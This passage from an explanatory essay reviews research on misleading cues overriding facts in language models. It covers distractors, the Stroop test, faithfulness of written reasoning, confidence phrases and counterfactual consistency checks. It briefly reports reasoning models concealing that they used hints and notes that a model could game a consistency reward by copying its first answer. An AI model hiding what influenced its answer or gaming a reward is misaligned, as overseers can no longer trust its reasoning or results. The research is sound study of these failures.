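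The natural experiment can't rule out that confusion makes a model write more, in which case the extra length would be a result of the error rather than its cause. DeepSeek R1's collapse fits this explanation, since it didn't occur when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 declined in both experiments, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

The effect of longer reasoning depends as much on the model as on the length. With the Python distractors, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's score to about 80 percent in the controlled experiment, raised o3's, and made no clear difference to DeepSeek R1's. In their written reasoning, models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractors, apparently because they try to use everything in the prompt, which is often a useful habit.

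In another version, Gema and colleagues framed the counting question like a famous paradox. In the controlled experiment, o3 did better on this version with more distractors. Ordinary distraction can't easily explain this improvement. The researchers suggest that the familiar framing made o3 expect a hard problem, and that the distractors hid the framing.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from several features. Longer reasoning led some models away from a sensible first guess and towards features that sounded plausible but were wrong. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

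Longer reasoning did not cause this harm on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, a 2023 set that contains irrelevant sentences, so an irrelevant sentence alone is not enough to make long reasoning harmful. On the scientific traps, reasoning lowered the failure rates. Reasoning probably helps when a problem needs work and can hurt when the answer is obvious and the prompt is full of suggestive material. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

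### Reading words instead of naming colours

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, Patel, Wang and Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Stroop task as images of up to 40 words. When words and colours conflicted, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of 40, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy declined more slowly, to 76 percent with 20 words and 24 percent with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. People stay at around 95 percent even in tests that last up to an hour.

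The length of the lists alone doesn't explain the collapse. Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that the models were nearly perfect when the images showed coloured strings of the letter X. Because this paired test changes only the cue, it shows that the models could see the colours and keep their place, and that the meaning of the words caused their errors. In lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to almost zero.

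Recognising the task didn't prevent errors either. In one conversation, Claude received a ten-word image with no instructions and identified it as a Stroop test, but got three of the ten colours wrong, much like the models that recognised a trap in SaliTrap and still fell for it.

The study's abstract, included in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, concludes that the attention mechanism is "fundamentally limited" in resolving such conflicts. This goes further than the evidence. The main experiment measured the behaviour of two models from 2024, and a smaller follow-up in September 2025 found a slight improvement in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller excess among large models in *CogBattery* is also evidence against a fixed limit, although those trials used text. Patel himself told Dolan that with more training data, models could probably handle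 longer lists reliably.

GPT-5 in thinking mode can solve the task perfectly by writing and running a program. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. That objection is fair in psychology, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the colours. The wrong answers in the atmospheric science study also came from programs, so code doesn't prevent overrides in general.

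Some vision systems make the error on a single word. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, on 23,338 images, nearly all of which showed a word that conflicted with its ink colour. CLIP identified 99.5 percent of the words but only 15.9 percent of the ink colours. Guessing among the ten colours would have given 10 percent.

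*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) tried several remedies at answer time on small open models. The best left an error rate of 4.0 percent on easy images and 12.5 percent on hard ones. The models seemed poor at naming text colours even without a misleading word, but this was mostly due to strict grading. The answer key used 59 fine distinctions, and "blue" counted as wrong for "denim". On 11 basic colours, two of the three models scored between 91 and 100 percent.

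### Whether written reasoning reveals the cue

A user can catch some overrides, but not all, by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-4o's reasoning described the joke about DNA as a hint, but Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning dismissed the aunt's parrot even though its answer followed that cue.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether answers depend on the written steps at all. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone and checked whether it reached the same answer. Their score is

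SLRC = *N* × (1 − *U*)

where *N* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer and *U* is the share that produce the answer on their own. On school mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.86, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.088 × (1 − 0.803) = 0.02.

Writing out steps raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics by 94 points, but removing a single step changed its answer only about 1 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and say that such a model's answers deserve more trust than its explanations. A less worrying possibility is that the model can fill in a missing step, just as someone reading a solution with the line "6 × 8 = 48" crossed out will usually still get the right total.

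The researchers credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Grok-4's low score can't count as independent support for this explanation, because xAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained the model's reasoning mode this way, and the researchers classified the model by its behaviour.

One of Basu and Chakraborty's smaller experiments is especially relevant because overrides involve a conflict between a cue and a fact. They gave models some film reviews with a single clue to the writer's opinion and others with conflicting clues, such as bad acting in a beautiful story. With conflicting clues, the share of reasoning steps that were necessary rose from 3 to 35 percent for Claude Opus and from 8 to 28 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Basu and Chakraborty say that models whose reasoning is otherwise decorative consistently relied on their steps most when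 clues conflicted. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, with a higher share on arithmetic (43 percent) than on the conflicting reviews (30 percent).

Even a high score wouldn't rule out an override. If a model applies Pythagoras's theorem to the carpenter's 60-degree angle, its answer may depend on every line of the calculation, even though the mistake was choosing that theorem in the first place. Basu and Chakraborty also cite a 2025 study of hidden hints by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen on the MedEinst team), in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1 to 20 percent of the cases where they had used one.

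The tone of a model's reasoning can also mislead readers about its confidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, examined which phrases in the reasoning of nine open models were associated with high confidence in the final answer. In some models, these included "perhaps" and "wait", which a reader would take as signs of doubt.

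The researchers then told the models to avoid the five phrases most closely linked to confidence. They report that this brings confidence closer to accuracy without harming performance, but their results don't support the claim about performance. The accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama fell from 62.0 to 25.1 percent, and Llama 3.3's fell from 38.2 to 28.2 percent. Telling models to use the phrases should have made their confidence less accurate, but it became more accurate in five of the nine models. So although the phrases correlate with confidence, the experiment is weak evidence that they cause it.

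### Counterfactual training and consistency checks

Training on paired questions has helped with lemmas and causal questions, but the tests used small models and mostly new questions of the same kind as the training pairs. When the pairs leave something out, a model can learn an overly broad rule, as BERT did with passive sentences.

Someone has to write those pairs and label the answers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a method called double counterfactual consistency, which needs only a few labelled examples. The model

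1. answers the original question,
2. changes one condition and answers the new question,
3. reverses the change and answers again.

The first and third questions are the same, so their answers should match. If they don't, the software discards the attempt and the model tries again. Getting matching answers took an average of 3.97 attempts across all the experiments.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on six open models, the largest being Phi-4, using altered versions of the school math problems in GSM8K. Some alterations added irrelevant information, and others a condition that changed the answer. The method improved most models' results on both kinds. It worsened the Qwen models' results on problems with irrelevant information when the prompt included worked examples, but improved them when the prompt contained only instructions. On altered programming questions, it improved results only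 for the Llama models and worsened them for the rest. On the original GSM8K, it gave little or no improvement over worked examples alone.

The comparison favors the method, which used about 12 answers (four attempts with three answers each), while the ordinary model gave one. A fairer baseline would be the most common of 12 answers from the ordinary model.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the first answer is right. Suppose a model answers 7.81 feet to the carpenter's problem, changes the angle to 90 degrees and answers 7.81, then changes it back and answers 7.81 again. It passes the check even though it used Pythagoras every time. The second answer reveals the error, because it should have been different from the first. In one case, Phi-4 failed the check because it didn't reverse its own change properly, so that failure is little evidence that its first answer was wrong.

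The researchers also rewarded agreement during training, which produced slightly larger gains on the altered school problems. Because all three answers appear in one text, a model can learn to earn the reward by copying its first answer, and the researchers had to stop training early to prevent this. Generating the three answers separately would prevent the copying but take more computation.

### Checks a user can make

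Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change what they ask. The table lists some simple checks and how far researchers have tested them.

| Check | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State the condition on which the answer depends | Yes | All ten models chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases on CORE-100 |
| Replace the misleading term or setting | Partly | New settings raised scores on easy versions of famous puzzles by 5 to 19 points |
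| Change one condition and ask again | Only as a way to measure models | Exposes both misses and over-applications |
| Ask for the method's conditions first | Yes, with mixed results | No reliable gain on CORE-100, but better judgements of lemmas after special training |
| Ask why each step is necessary | On one model | Necessary steps rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent |
| Ask the altered question in a new conversation | No | Should stop the model from copying its first answer |

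Stating the condition in the prompt is the remedy with the best evidence. But it only helps users who have already thought of the condition, and a user who remembers, for example, that the car has to be at the car wash doesn't need to ask the model.

Replacing a word probably works better than keeping it and explaining its new meaning. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave words new meanings in the prompt and found that the old meanings still interfered in the four models tested, most of all when the new meaning was arbitrary. Interference was also stronger when the prompt presented the new meaning as a game rule than when it was written like a technical document. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may cope better. However, replacing a word can remove something the model needs, as the experiments with drug names showed.

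*Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) mentions chain-of-defensive-thought, a 2025 method for prompts that include documents. It makes models more robust by having them explicitly check their references.

GPT-5.4's error rates on CORE-100 suggest how well changing a condition could detect errors. If its errors on the two versions were independent, its answers would differ in 66 percent of pairs, and both would be right in 96 percent of those. In the other 34 percent, it would give the same answer twice, so one of the two must be wrong, but the check wouldn't show which. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands a situation may get both versions wrong.

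The user has to know that the change should affect the answer, but doesn't need to know the answer itself. The carpenter doesn't need the law of cosines to see that opening the boards from 60 to 90 degrees moves their free ends further apart. If the model gives 7.81 feet for both angles, he knows not to cut the third board yet.
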